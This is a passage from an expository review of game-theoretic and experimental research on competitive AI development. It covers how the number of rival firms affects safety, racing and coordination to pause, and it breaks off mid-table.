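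The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one firm can block something good. If a joint slowdown needs every firm's consent, and each firm has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the slowdown harmful, a group of four has about a 50 percent chance of failing to agree.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested for the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. People usually acted alone too often. But they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more careful when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A small group of developers may therefore be less prone to the curse, both because fewer of them could misjudge the risk and because each is more cautious.

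Waiting for general agreement also stops people who are right when most others are wrong. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede history does not clearly support a rule of conformity. The case for caution is strongest for actions that nobody can undo.

### Why multiplying separate chances misleads

These calculations, like the earlier one of what one refusal prevents, treat the events as independent. But developers hire from the same pool of researchers and train their models in similar ways. If all ten firms' models had the same hidden flaw, the chance of a disaster might be closer to 2 percent than to 18 percent, though the disaster could be larger.

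Treating firms' decisions as independent is a more tempting mistake when estimating the chance of cooperation. Suppose ten firms are waiting to see whether a government will enforce a safety agreement, and each will accept if it does and refuse if it doesn't. If the chance of enforcement is 80 percent, the chance that all ten accept is also 80 percent. Multiplying the firms' individual chances would wrongly give 51 percent for three firms and 11 percent for ten, which makes a large agreement look hopeless.

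Firms may also respond to one another. If the first firm has an 80 percent chance of accepting, and each later firm has a 95 percent chance once all those before it have accepted, ten firms reach full agreement 50 percent of the time. The order in which firms decide matters, as does whether they can see what the others have done. One refusal may also make the others refuse.

When firms cannot see each other's choices, they can make the pessimistic calculation come true by acting on it. In a version of the earlier stag hunt with *n* firms, being careful pays only if the chance that all the others will be careful is more than 50 percent. If each firm thinks each rival has an independent 80 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all its rivals are careful is 51 percent with three rivals and 41 percent with four. Four such firms would therefore all be careful, but five would all rush,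 even though each thought that any given rival would probably be careful.

### Experiments with the weakest link

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment. Participants chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Someone who chose 7 while anyone else chose 1 earned 10 cents. Any effort level is a Nash equilibrium if everyone chooses it, so the only reason to choose a low number is fear that somebody else will.

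In groups of 14 to 16, people acted on that fear. After the third round, the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups. When the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached an effort of 7. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) combined these results with later ones from similar experiments. The table shows the lowest effort in each group by the fifth round.

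| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Much of the damage came from adding a third player. The number of players had a much stronger effect here than in the public goods experiments, and the effect appeared at the group sizes that matter for frontier AI.

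Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, argues that most people seem to think high effort is worth the risk in a small group but not in a large one, and that these beliefs are self-confirming. Even if each person has only a small chance of choosing low effort, somebody in a large group is likely to choose it.

Van Huyck and colleagues solved the problem temporarily by making effort free. In the large groups, 84 percent of people immediately chose the highest effort level, 7, and 96 percent did by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, 84 percent were choosing the lowest level, 1, within five rounds. A subsidy for safety work might get many firms to cooperate, but this result suggests that they would not keep cooperating after it ended.

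Weber found that the way a group reaches its size also matters. Five groups that started with 12 people all fell to the lowest effort level. Weber started other groups as pairs and added people slowly, usually one at a time, showing each newcomer the group's past results. Of nine such groups, three still had a minimum effort of 7 when they reached 12 members, and two more kept a minimum of 3 or above for at least two rounds at that size. Three other groups grew in the same way, but their newcomers did not know the history, and all three had fallen to a minimum of 1 by the time they had eight members. Two or three developers with a good safety record might therefore keep it as others join, if the entrants know about it and arrive slowly.

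In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) got large groups to coordinate well by letting people leave groups and letting groups merge. AI developers cannot escape shared risk by leaving a group, since a firm that refuses to work with a reckless rival still suffers if that rival causes a disaster.

Uncertainty about how much effort is enough makes cooperation harder. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) studied groups that had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. This uncertainty did more harm under the weakest-link rule than when contributions were added together, because nobody could make up for one person's low contribution. Developers similarly do not know how much testing would make a powerful model safe.

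### When one success is enough

Extra firms look most useful when only one has to succeed. Suppose each firm has an independent 30 percent chance of finding a safety method that everyone needs and can use. The chance that at least one succeeds is 66 percent with three firms and 97 percent with ten.

The figure for ten firms assumes that all of them keep trying. Suppose the method is worth 100 to each firm and an attempt costs 10. If three other firms are trying, a fourth attempt raises the chance of success by 10.3 percentage points, so it is worth 10.3 to the firm that makes it. A fifth is worth only 7.2, which is less than it costs. Four firms therefore try, the rest wait, and the chance of success stays at 76 percent however many more firms enter. All ten would be better off sharing the cost of ten attempts, because even the tenth is worth about 12 to them together.

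Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the most free riding under the best-shot rule and the least under the weakest-link rule. This fits Van Huyck and colleagues' results better than it may seem, because the weakest-link problem is one of trust. Nobody can free ride on a sea wall by leaving a gap in it. Harrison and Hirshleifer had people choose in turn, which removed much of the uncertainty because later players could see what earlier ones had done.

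### Where AI safety fits

Nobody has measured how developers' safety efforts combine, so matching them to Hirshleifer's cases relies on reasoning. Reports of accidents and near misses probably add up, since each teaches the other firms something. Protecting model weights from theft is closer to the weakest-link case, because a thief can steal a powerful model from whichever firm guards one least well. Refusing to help someone make a weapon is also closer to the weakest-link case, and *n* there includes any firm in the competitive fringe whose model is capable enough to help. A way to detect deception in AI models would be a best-shot good if its inventor published it.

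A published safety method protects people only if every firm uses it, even though one firm may be enough to find it. The next table combines the earlier examples, giving each firm a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 30 percent chance of finding a method that lowers this risk for all of them. It assumes that every firm looks for such a method, that the finder shares it before any disaster, and that extra rivals do not make any firm move faster.

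| Each firm's risk once it uses the method | Total risk, 1 firm | Total risk, 3 firms | Total risk, 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the method does nothing) | 2.0% | 5.9% | 18.3% |
| 0.5% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.5% |

Ten firms are more dangerous than three if the safety method is only fairly good, but safer if it removes nearly all of the risk, because ten firms are much more likely to find it. In the second case, the risk with ten firms is 1.5 percent if all of them look for the method, and 5.1 percent if only four look and the other six wait.

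## Races to be first: what adding a competitor does to speed and safety

In a race, being first is worth much more than being second, so a firm may spend more or take less care to get ahead. Adding a competitor makes the outcome more dangerous in some models of such races but not in others.

The simplest model is a contest for a prize worth *V*. Each firm chooses how much effort to spend, pays for it whether or not it wins, and has a chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. If one firm spends *x* and its rivals together spend *R*, its expected profit is

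*Vx*/(*x* + *R*) − *x*

One more unit of effort raises the first term by *VR*/(*x* + *R*)², and the firm stops adding effort when this gain falls to 1. If all *n* firms are alike, each puts in (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² units of effort, for a total of (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*.

| Number of firms | Effort per firm | Total effort | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25*V* | 0.50*V* | 0.25*V* |
| 3 | 0.22*V* | 0.67*V* | 0.11*V* |
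| 5 | 0.16*V* | 0.80*V* | 0.04*V* |
| 10 | 0.09*V* | 0.90*V* | 0.01*V* |

Adding a competitor makes each firm try less hard, because the same effort raises its chance of winning by less. But total effort rises, and five firms together put in effort worth 80 percent of the prize.

Economists have built similar models of patent races, in which more effort also brings the invention sooner. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for all its research at the start. With more rivals, each firm does less research, but the invention arrives earlier. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption in 1980, so that firms pay as they go until somebody wins, and found that each firm then works faster when it has more rivals.

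A firm gains more from winning today when it has more rivals, because the place in the race that it gives up by winning is worth less. If the prize is 100 and a place in the race is worth 40, winning today gains the firm 60. If extra rivals reduce the value of a place to 20, winning today gains it 80. Buying a data centre is closer to Loury's model and paying researchers every month is closer to Lee and Wilde's, but neither model includes safety.

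### When only the winner's carelessness matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds safety to a model of a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, because dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score.

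A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e*, the team's *enmity*, is how much it minds a rival's success. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all of them choose the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it. The cut also makes its AI more likely to fail, by ε, but this costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, or

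*s* = µ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Adding teams doesn't change what a team gains by cutting safety, but it reduces the harm it can expect, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

Armstrong and his co-authors also considered two cases in which teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones have less need to. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it cuts safety just enough that overtaking it would not be worthwhile for the second-best team.

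The table shows the chance of a disaster, calculated from their formulas, in a fierce race (*e* = 1, µ = 2) and in a milder one where teams mind losing less and skill matters more (*e* = 0.5, µ = 4).

| Race and what teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce, no capabilities | 0% | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| Fierce, own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% | 82% |
| Fierce, all capabilities | 42% | 53% | 67% | 82% |
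| Milder, no capabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Milder, own capability | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 34% |
| Milder, all capabilities | 12% | 17% | 27% | 44% |

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can make disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and the best of several teams is seldom weak. In the milder race, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 3.1 percent with three. However, a team of any given capability also takes less care when it has more rivals. With ten teams, this second effect outweighs the first, and the risk is 34 percent. As long as teams mind losing at all, a large enough number of them makes disaster almost certain.

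In this model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities never makes the race safer than knowing nothing. This is consistent with the earlier stag hunt, where an inspector could help by showing each firm that the other was testing properly. That inspector provided a different kind of information, about how careful a rival was.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of an article published in 2024, traces part of the result to an extreme assumption in Armstrong's model, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. When luck also affects who wins, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, because teams compete less when they learn that they are far apart. Emery, Park and Trager also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and find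 that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions have more effect on the risk of disaster. Their model has only two competitors, so they do not test the effect of adding a third.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms everyone. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI has turned from positive to negative for them.

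A small example produces the same results, though its numbers and formulas are not from their paper. Suppose *n* equal firms share a fixed pool of resources. If they spent all of it on speed, AGI would take one year on average, and if they spent a quarter of it on speed, four years. Each firm's chance of being first is its share of the total spending on speed. The chance that AGI causes a catastrophe equals the fraction of the winner's resources spent on speed. The winner gets 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 100 if there is one. Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year.

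| Number of firms | Fraction spent on speed (also the risk of catastrophe) | Average years to AGI | Expected payoff per firm | Risk if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 6.9 | 42 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 4.5 | 12 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 4.0 | 0 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 3.7 | −9 | 27.8% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 3.4 | −16 | 29.9% |

If *p* is the risk of catastrophe, the arrival of AGI is worth 100(1 − *p*)/*n* − 100*p* on average to each of *n* firms. With three firms, *p* is 0.25 and the expected value is 25 − 25, or zero. With more than three, it is negative, because each firm is less likely to win the prize and a catastrophe is more likely.

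In an article published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that firms would keep racing for something with a negative expected value "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would harm them even if they had left the market, so they may as well try to win. In the article's example, each of five racing firms expects to lose 9. A firm that dropped out while the other four kept racing as before would expect to lose 19, because it would still face the risk but could no longer win the prize. If all five stopped, none would lose anything.

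The critical number depends on how much each firm would lose in a catastrophe. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the critical number falls to just over two. Firms are then much more careful, and the risk at the critical number is about 4.5 percent instead of 25 percent, but with so much to lose, even that risk outweighs a 50 percent chance at the prize. So even a few firms can end up in a race that none of them should want. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region" in a race between a leader and a follower, where competition can force firms to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it.

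Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more, as the last column of the table shows. As in Lee and Wilde's patent race, each firm compares winning now with staying in the race. With two firms, staying in the race has a positive value, and doubling everyone's resources raises that value by bringing AGI closer. Each firm is then less desperate to win immediately and puts a larger fraction of its resources into safety. With five firms, staying in the race has a negative value, which becomes more negative as AGI gets closer, so each firm rushes more. Limits on computing power would therefore delay AGI in both cases, but could lower the risk of doom in a crowded race and raise it in a race between two firms.

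The effect of adding firms also depends on whether they split a fixed pool of resources or bring their own. If five firms share the pool that three shared in the example, the risk rises from 25 to 27.3 percent and AGI takes 3.7 years. If the two new firms each bring as much as each of the original three has, the risk is slightly higher, at 27.7 percent, but AGI takes 2.2 years. Entry by well-funded companies may therefore affect the time left to prepare more than it affects how carelessly each firm behaves.

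A firm can sometimes gain by committing to be a little more careful, because its rival responds by slowing down, though not by enough to make a large commitment worthwhile. In the two-firm case, if one firm could commit to spending only 20 percent on speed, its rival would choose 21.6 percent instead of 22.1, and the first firm's expected payoff would rise from 11.6 to 11.9. If it committed to 10 percent, its rival would drop to 19.5 percent, but the first firm's expected payoff would fall to 8.5.

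The Harris School of Public Policy article suggests that this kind of race could explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that binds every developer reduces the pressure on each one. The article also reports that a government project that puts safety first could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private firms to be more cautious. Such a project would add a competitor, but one very different from the firms in the table.

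### A model in which two is the most dangerous number

Polborn, one of that paper's three authors, had reached almost the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), a single developer is careful and two are reckless, but adding more competitors usually reduces the recklessness.

Each firm chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, for example how much an AI may do independently. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown level they trigger a catastrophe for everyone. This threshold is the same for all firms, so only the loosest firm's choice affects the risk. If there is no catastrophe, the firms compete for a prize, and α measures how much a lead in strength helps a firm win. The value of winning, π, is expressed as a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe. A firm with π = 0.1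 would accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe for a 10 percent chance of winning.

A firm with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival can relax them without adding to the danger. It always gains by doing so, and all the firms end up equally loose. Total recklessness by everyone is then always an equilibrium, but there may be safer ones as well. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the lowest risk that the firms can sustain is

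1/(1 + *n*²(1 + π/*n*)/((*n* − 1)απ))

| Number of firms | Lowest sustainable risk, π = 0.1, α = 3 | Lowest sustainable risk, π = 0.1, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

The formula contains (*n* − 1)/*n*², which is also each firm's effort as a share of the prize in the simple contest. That effort falls as firms join, because a small lead over nine rivals is worth less than a small lead over one. Total effort still rises in the simple contest, but it doesn't matter in this model because the risk depends only on the least careful firm.

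Polborn's model differs from Armstrong and colleagues' mainly in who suffers from a firm's carelessness, and when. In Armstrong's, a careless team causes a disaster only if it wins, and it seldom wins against many rivals. In Polborn's, all the firms' systems are in use, so a firm that goes further than the others endangers itself whether or not it wins the prize. Each assumption suits a danger that frontier AI could plausibly pose. Armstrong's suits a danger that comes from whichever system first becomes very powerful, and Polborn's suits one that any widely used system could cause.

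How much firms mind losing also matters. Polborn's result requires that firms value winning no more than avoiding a catastrophe. If they value winning three times as much, and α is 1, the risk is 23 percent with two firms, 25 percent with three and 23 percent again with five. In Armstrong's fierce race, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, so a team that expects to lose has little reason to be careful. If teams in that model did not mind losing, none would take any risk, however many there were.

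Several of Polborn's other assumptions favour large numbers, and changing them could reverse the result:

- **The new firm resembles the old ones.** The most reckless firm sets the level for everyone. With α = 3, three firms with π = 0.1 can keep the risk at 6.1 percent. If a fourth joins with π = 0.5, the lowest sustainable risk is 20 percent.
- **All the technologies fail together.** If each firm instead had its own independent threshold and they all made the same choices as before, two firms would face a total risk of 13 percent and ten a total risk of 23 percent.
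- **Firms reach the safest equilibrium.** Polborn follows Hirshleifer in treating this as the natural outcome. But in the weakest-link experiments that Weber compared, pairs usually reached it and larger groups seldom did.

The last point is probably the most damaging, because Polborn's model predicts that a third firm makes the race safer, but groups of three in those experiments already did much worse than pairs.

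### Releasing too early or too late

A developer also has to decide when to release a model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product immediately or test it for a period first. Either product may be unsafe, and the two tend to share faults because developers use similar methods. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the later market, for instance because it learns from its users' data.

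Suppose two firms' products are either both safe, with a probability of 80 percent, or both unsafe, and testing would show which. Releasing immediately costs a firm 5 on average. If the products are safe, the later market is worth 100. If both firms wait, they split that market and each expects 0.8 × 50 = 40. If only one releases early and wins 70 percent of the market by doing so, it expects 0.8 × 70 − 5 = 51, and the other expects 0.8 × 30 = 24. If both release early, each expects 40 − 5 = 35. Each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both do, although they would earn more if both waited.

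Competition can also delay releases. If tests reveal little and the products are very similar, each firm may prefer to let the other find out whether the product is safe. Fewer firms then release early than would maximise their joint profit. As the probability that the products are unsafe rises, the outcome in the model shifts from a rush to release, to too little early release, and then to no early release, when competition makes no difference. These results depend on firms being able to withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm, which may not be possible if the product is an AI model with published weights.

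Choi and colleagues model only two firms, so they can compare competition with coordination but not two competitors with five. More firms would probably strengthen both effects, because each firm would have more rivals who might test the market for it and more who might reach the market first. Which effect is larger would depend on how much of the market a firm secures by releasing early.

### Races with people and language models

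*To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which each firm develops either safely or unsafely in every round, and firms tend to copy strategies that earn more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for *n* firms. The firms divide a benefit of 4 according to their speed, which is 1 for a safe firm and 1.5 for an unsafe one, and each safe firm pays a cost of 1.

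When all its rivals are safe, a firm gains 1.4 per round by being unsafe if there are two firms and 1.3 if there are five, so the number of firms hardly changes the immediate temptation. It matters much more for the prize of 100, which goes to the firm furthest ahead at the end and is shared in a tie. Over an average race of nine rounds against safe rivals, always being unsafe beats always being safe if the firm's chance of losing everything is below about 51 percent with two firms, or 83 percent with five. The threshold is higher with five because safe firms would each get only a fifth of the prize, rather than half, so a firm gains more by breaking away. These figures assume that rivals stay safe, and unsafe play would have less of an advantage if they copied it.

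In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the two-player version online. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. A winner who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was highest for a player who was unsafe in every round, at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

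The researchers set out to test whether people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and whether people's general attitude to risk predicted how they played. They found neither effect. The results that gave the paper its title come from later, exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

Participants responded to their rivals' moves. When a participant had just played safely and the two were roughly level, the odds of an unsafe move next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafely. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played safely, being one step further ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of unsafe play. This was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first moves.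 After a participant's own unsafe move, being further ahead was instead associated with higher estimated odds of unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, since each move depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

In this experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the results can show how people respond to a rival who is pulling ahead, but not whether they would hold back to avoid a disaster that would harm everyone.

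Pham and colleagues had language models compete in races of two to five players. The next table shows what share of two OpenAI models' choices were unsafe in 180 races with three or more players.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Unsafe play rose when a fourth player joined and fell when a fifth did. The difference between the two models was far larger than any difference between group sizes. Telling a model to act as a more risk-seeking executive also had a much larger effect than group size. Across the seven models Pham and colleagues tested this way, moving from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

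Even the small differences between group sizes are hard to interpret, because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and there was no matching two-player condition. It is also unclear how well the players understood the race. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

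Neither experiment isolates the effect of the number of competitors on humans, because people raced only in pairs. All the races with three, four or five competitors were between language models.

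## When rivals slow down together to avoid a common disaster

Real developers can respond when a rival slows down, but in most of these race models firms choose their speed or level of care only once. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and study why such coordination is difficult. In their next paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), they work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

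### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow as that firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms ignore harm to anyone else, so firms that cared about the public would slow down more readily.

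A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so profits grow if both firms advance together. Pacing means that both firms develop at speed *g*, exactly on the threshold.

Suppose the hazard, the rate at which disasters happen, is constant whenever a firm is above the threshold. Profits grow at α − β if both firms race and at *g*(α − β) if both pace. By pacing together, the firms give up (1 − *g*)(α − β) of growth and avoid the hazard, so both gain if the hazard is larger than the growth they give up.

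A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more than it would if both slowed down, because it loses (1 − *g*)α of growth and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down alone can be worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, and only while the firm is ahead, because once the rival catches up, the rival alone exposes both firms to disaster.

These two amounts are the cut-offs in Fudenberg and Koh's main result. Where risk grows with distance, they use the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make an endless race worth as much to the firms as it is under the growing risk. In their example, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

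| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cut-offs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

The effective hazard in the example is 0.9, so either outcome is possible. The unit of time is arbitrary, but if firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, the example's discount rate of 3 per unit means that one unit is 30 years. The hazard is then 3 percent a year, which lies between the cut-offs of about 1.7 and 3.3 percent. Both cut-offs are amounts of profit growth that a firm gives up, so if an industry's profits grew much faster, the annual risk would have to be proportionately higher before its firms preferred to pace.

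Below the lower cut-off, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. The firms have no reason to cooperate on slowing down, even if the public would much prefer it, and threats of retaliation cannot help. Between the cut-offs, the game resembles a stag hunt, since each firm would rather pace if the other does. Patience matters less than it does for price agreements, because a rival sees any acceleration at once and a firm that cheats gains no lead. With a constant hazard, the cut-offs do not depend on the discount rate.

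Faster safety progress makes pacing easier by reducing the growth that firms give up. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-offs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out a permanent race. But safety research can also backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows how this can happen when two states race to use a dangerous technology. Each state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. Making a powerful version somewhat safer may tempt a state to use it instead of the weaker one, which can raise total risk.

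### Why a leader may wait

Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and has just reached the safety threshold. It can keep racing, or move at speed *g* while its rival catches up. In the example, its lead is 0.1 units of capability and disappears after 0.2 units of time if it waits. The table shows how much each option is worth to the leader, per unit of its initial profit. Fudenberg and Koh report the first and last figures, and the middle one follows from their formulas.

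| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Both firms race for good | 0.345 |
| The leader waits, and both then pace | 0.370 |
| The leader waits, but its rival never slows down | 0.340 |

The leader does better by waiting if its rival will pace after catching up. If the rival will race regardless, the leader does better by racing, because waiting gives it only a short period without risk. At a constant hazard of 1.2, above the upper cut-off, the same wait would be better than racing even against a rival that never slowed down (0.322 compared with 0.313).

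Firms may also wait too long to slow down. If they are already far above the threshold, pausing means losing growth for a long time while the danger continues. With a constant hazard of 3 percent a year and the other numbers as before, two evenly matched firms would race rather than pause unless safety could catch up within about 3.7 years.

In this model, the leader can safely let its rival catch up because only the more capable firm creates danger. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is behind can cut corners by using a version of the technology it does not yet understand. It will do this if it is close behind and very hostile to the leader, in which case the shared risk falls when it catches up. If it is far behind or only moderately hostile, it holds back unless it catches up, and a close race is more dangerous. Whether a leader makes the world safer by waiting therefore depends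 on how its rival behaves while behind.

### Hidden models

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see exactly how capable the other is. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a capability and deploying it. Until a firm deploys its new model, the model is hidden from the rival and produces neither profit nor risk.

A firm can now race in secret for the whole length of the delay. If the delay is two years and *g* is 0.5, it builds a lead equal to two years of progress at the paced speed before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but with both firms at top speed, the lead never closes. Each firm may therefore gain by cheating even if both prefer pacing together to racing together, so a long enough delay turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

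Pacing fails below the lower cut-off and can last above the upper one, regardless of the delay. Between the two, it lasts only if the delay is short enough. The next table applies the formula to the earlier example, again with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 10 percent a year.

| Annual hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7% | None |
| 1.8% | 1 year |
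| 2.0% | 2.6 years |
| 2.5% | 8 years |
| 3.0% | 18 years |
| 3.3% or more | Any |

In this example, a delay of a few months would matter only if the hazard were barely above the lower cut-off. But profits here grow slowly, at 6.7 percent a year for a firm racing against a paused rival. If the rates of growth, discounting and risk were all ten times as high, each delay in the table would be a tenth as long. A hazard of 20 percent a year would then allow a delay of only about three months.

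### What outside evaluators would change

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, which would shorten the delay before rivals learn of it. For example, an evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could work inside each company. The evaluator would have to tell rivals how capable the internal models are, since advising a company privately about its safety would leave its rivals just as uninformed. Even then, racing together remains an equilibrium whatever the length of the delay, so evaluators can make pacing possible, but firms would still need some other reason to expect it of each other.

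The second half of *Racing to Ruin* examines that expectation. The model there differs in that a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger ends once every firm has stopped. If each firm sees immediately when another stops, the race ends by a definite point in every equilibrium, because the last firm still racing would rather stop too, and every firm can foresee this. If firms learn slowly enough that others have stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which they race forever.

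Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If they have more trust, they may either stop together or race forever. If they have still more, a firm is willing to stop first, and two willing firms become unlikely to race forever.

When firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, a firm loses less by stopping first, because a willing rival soon follows. But it also loses less by racing until the rival has provably stopped, which undermines a plan to stop together. In one example, a year of racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster, and each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes three years on average, the firms can stop together. If it takes one year, they always race. If it takes six months, stopping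 becomes possible again, because a firm would risk going first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse between firms that hardly trust each other. If each firm instead sees an even chance that its rival is willing, and news takes two years, two willing firms would race forever at most 4 percent of the time.

### Why a worse disaster might not deter anyone

In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, a higher risk of disaster favours pacing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the paper that describes a "suicide region", concludes instead that making the disaster worse does not slow the race.

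Suppose AGI is worth 50 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other firm. Deployment costs 10 and has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs each firm 200. The first to deploy expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10. The other firm expects −40, because a disaster would hurt it too. The next table shows this case and one where the disaster is twice as bad.

| What happens | Payoff if a disaster costs 200 | Payoff if a disaster costs 400 |
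|---|---|---|
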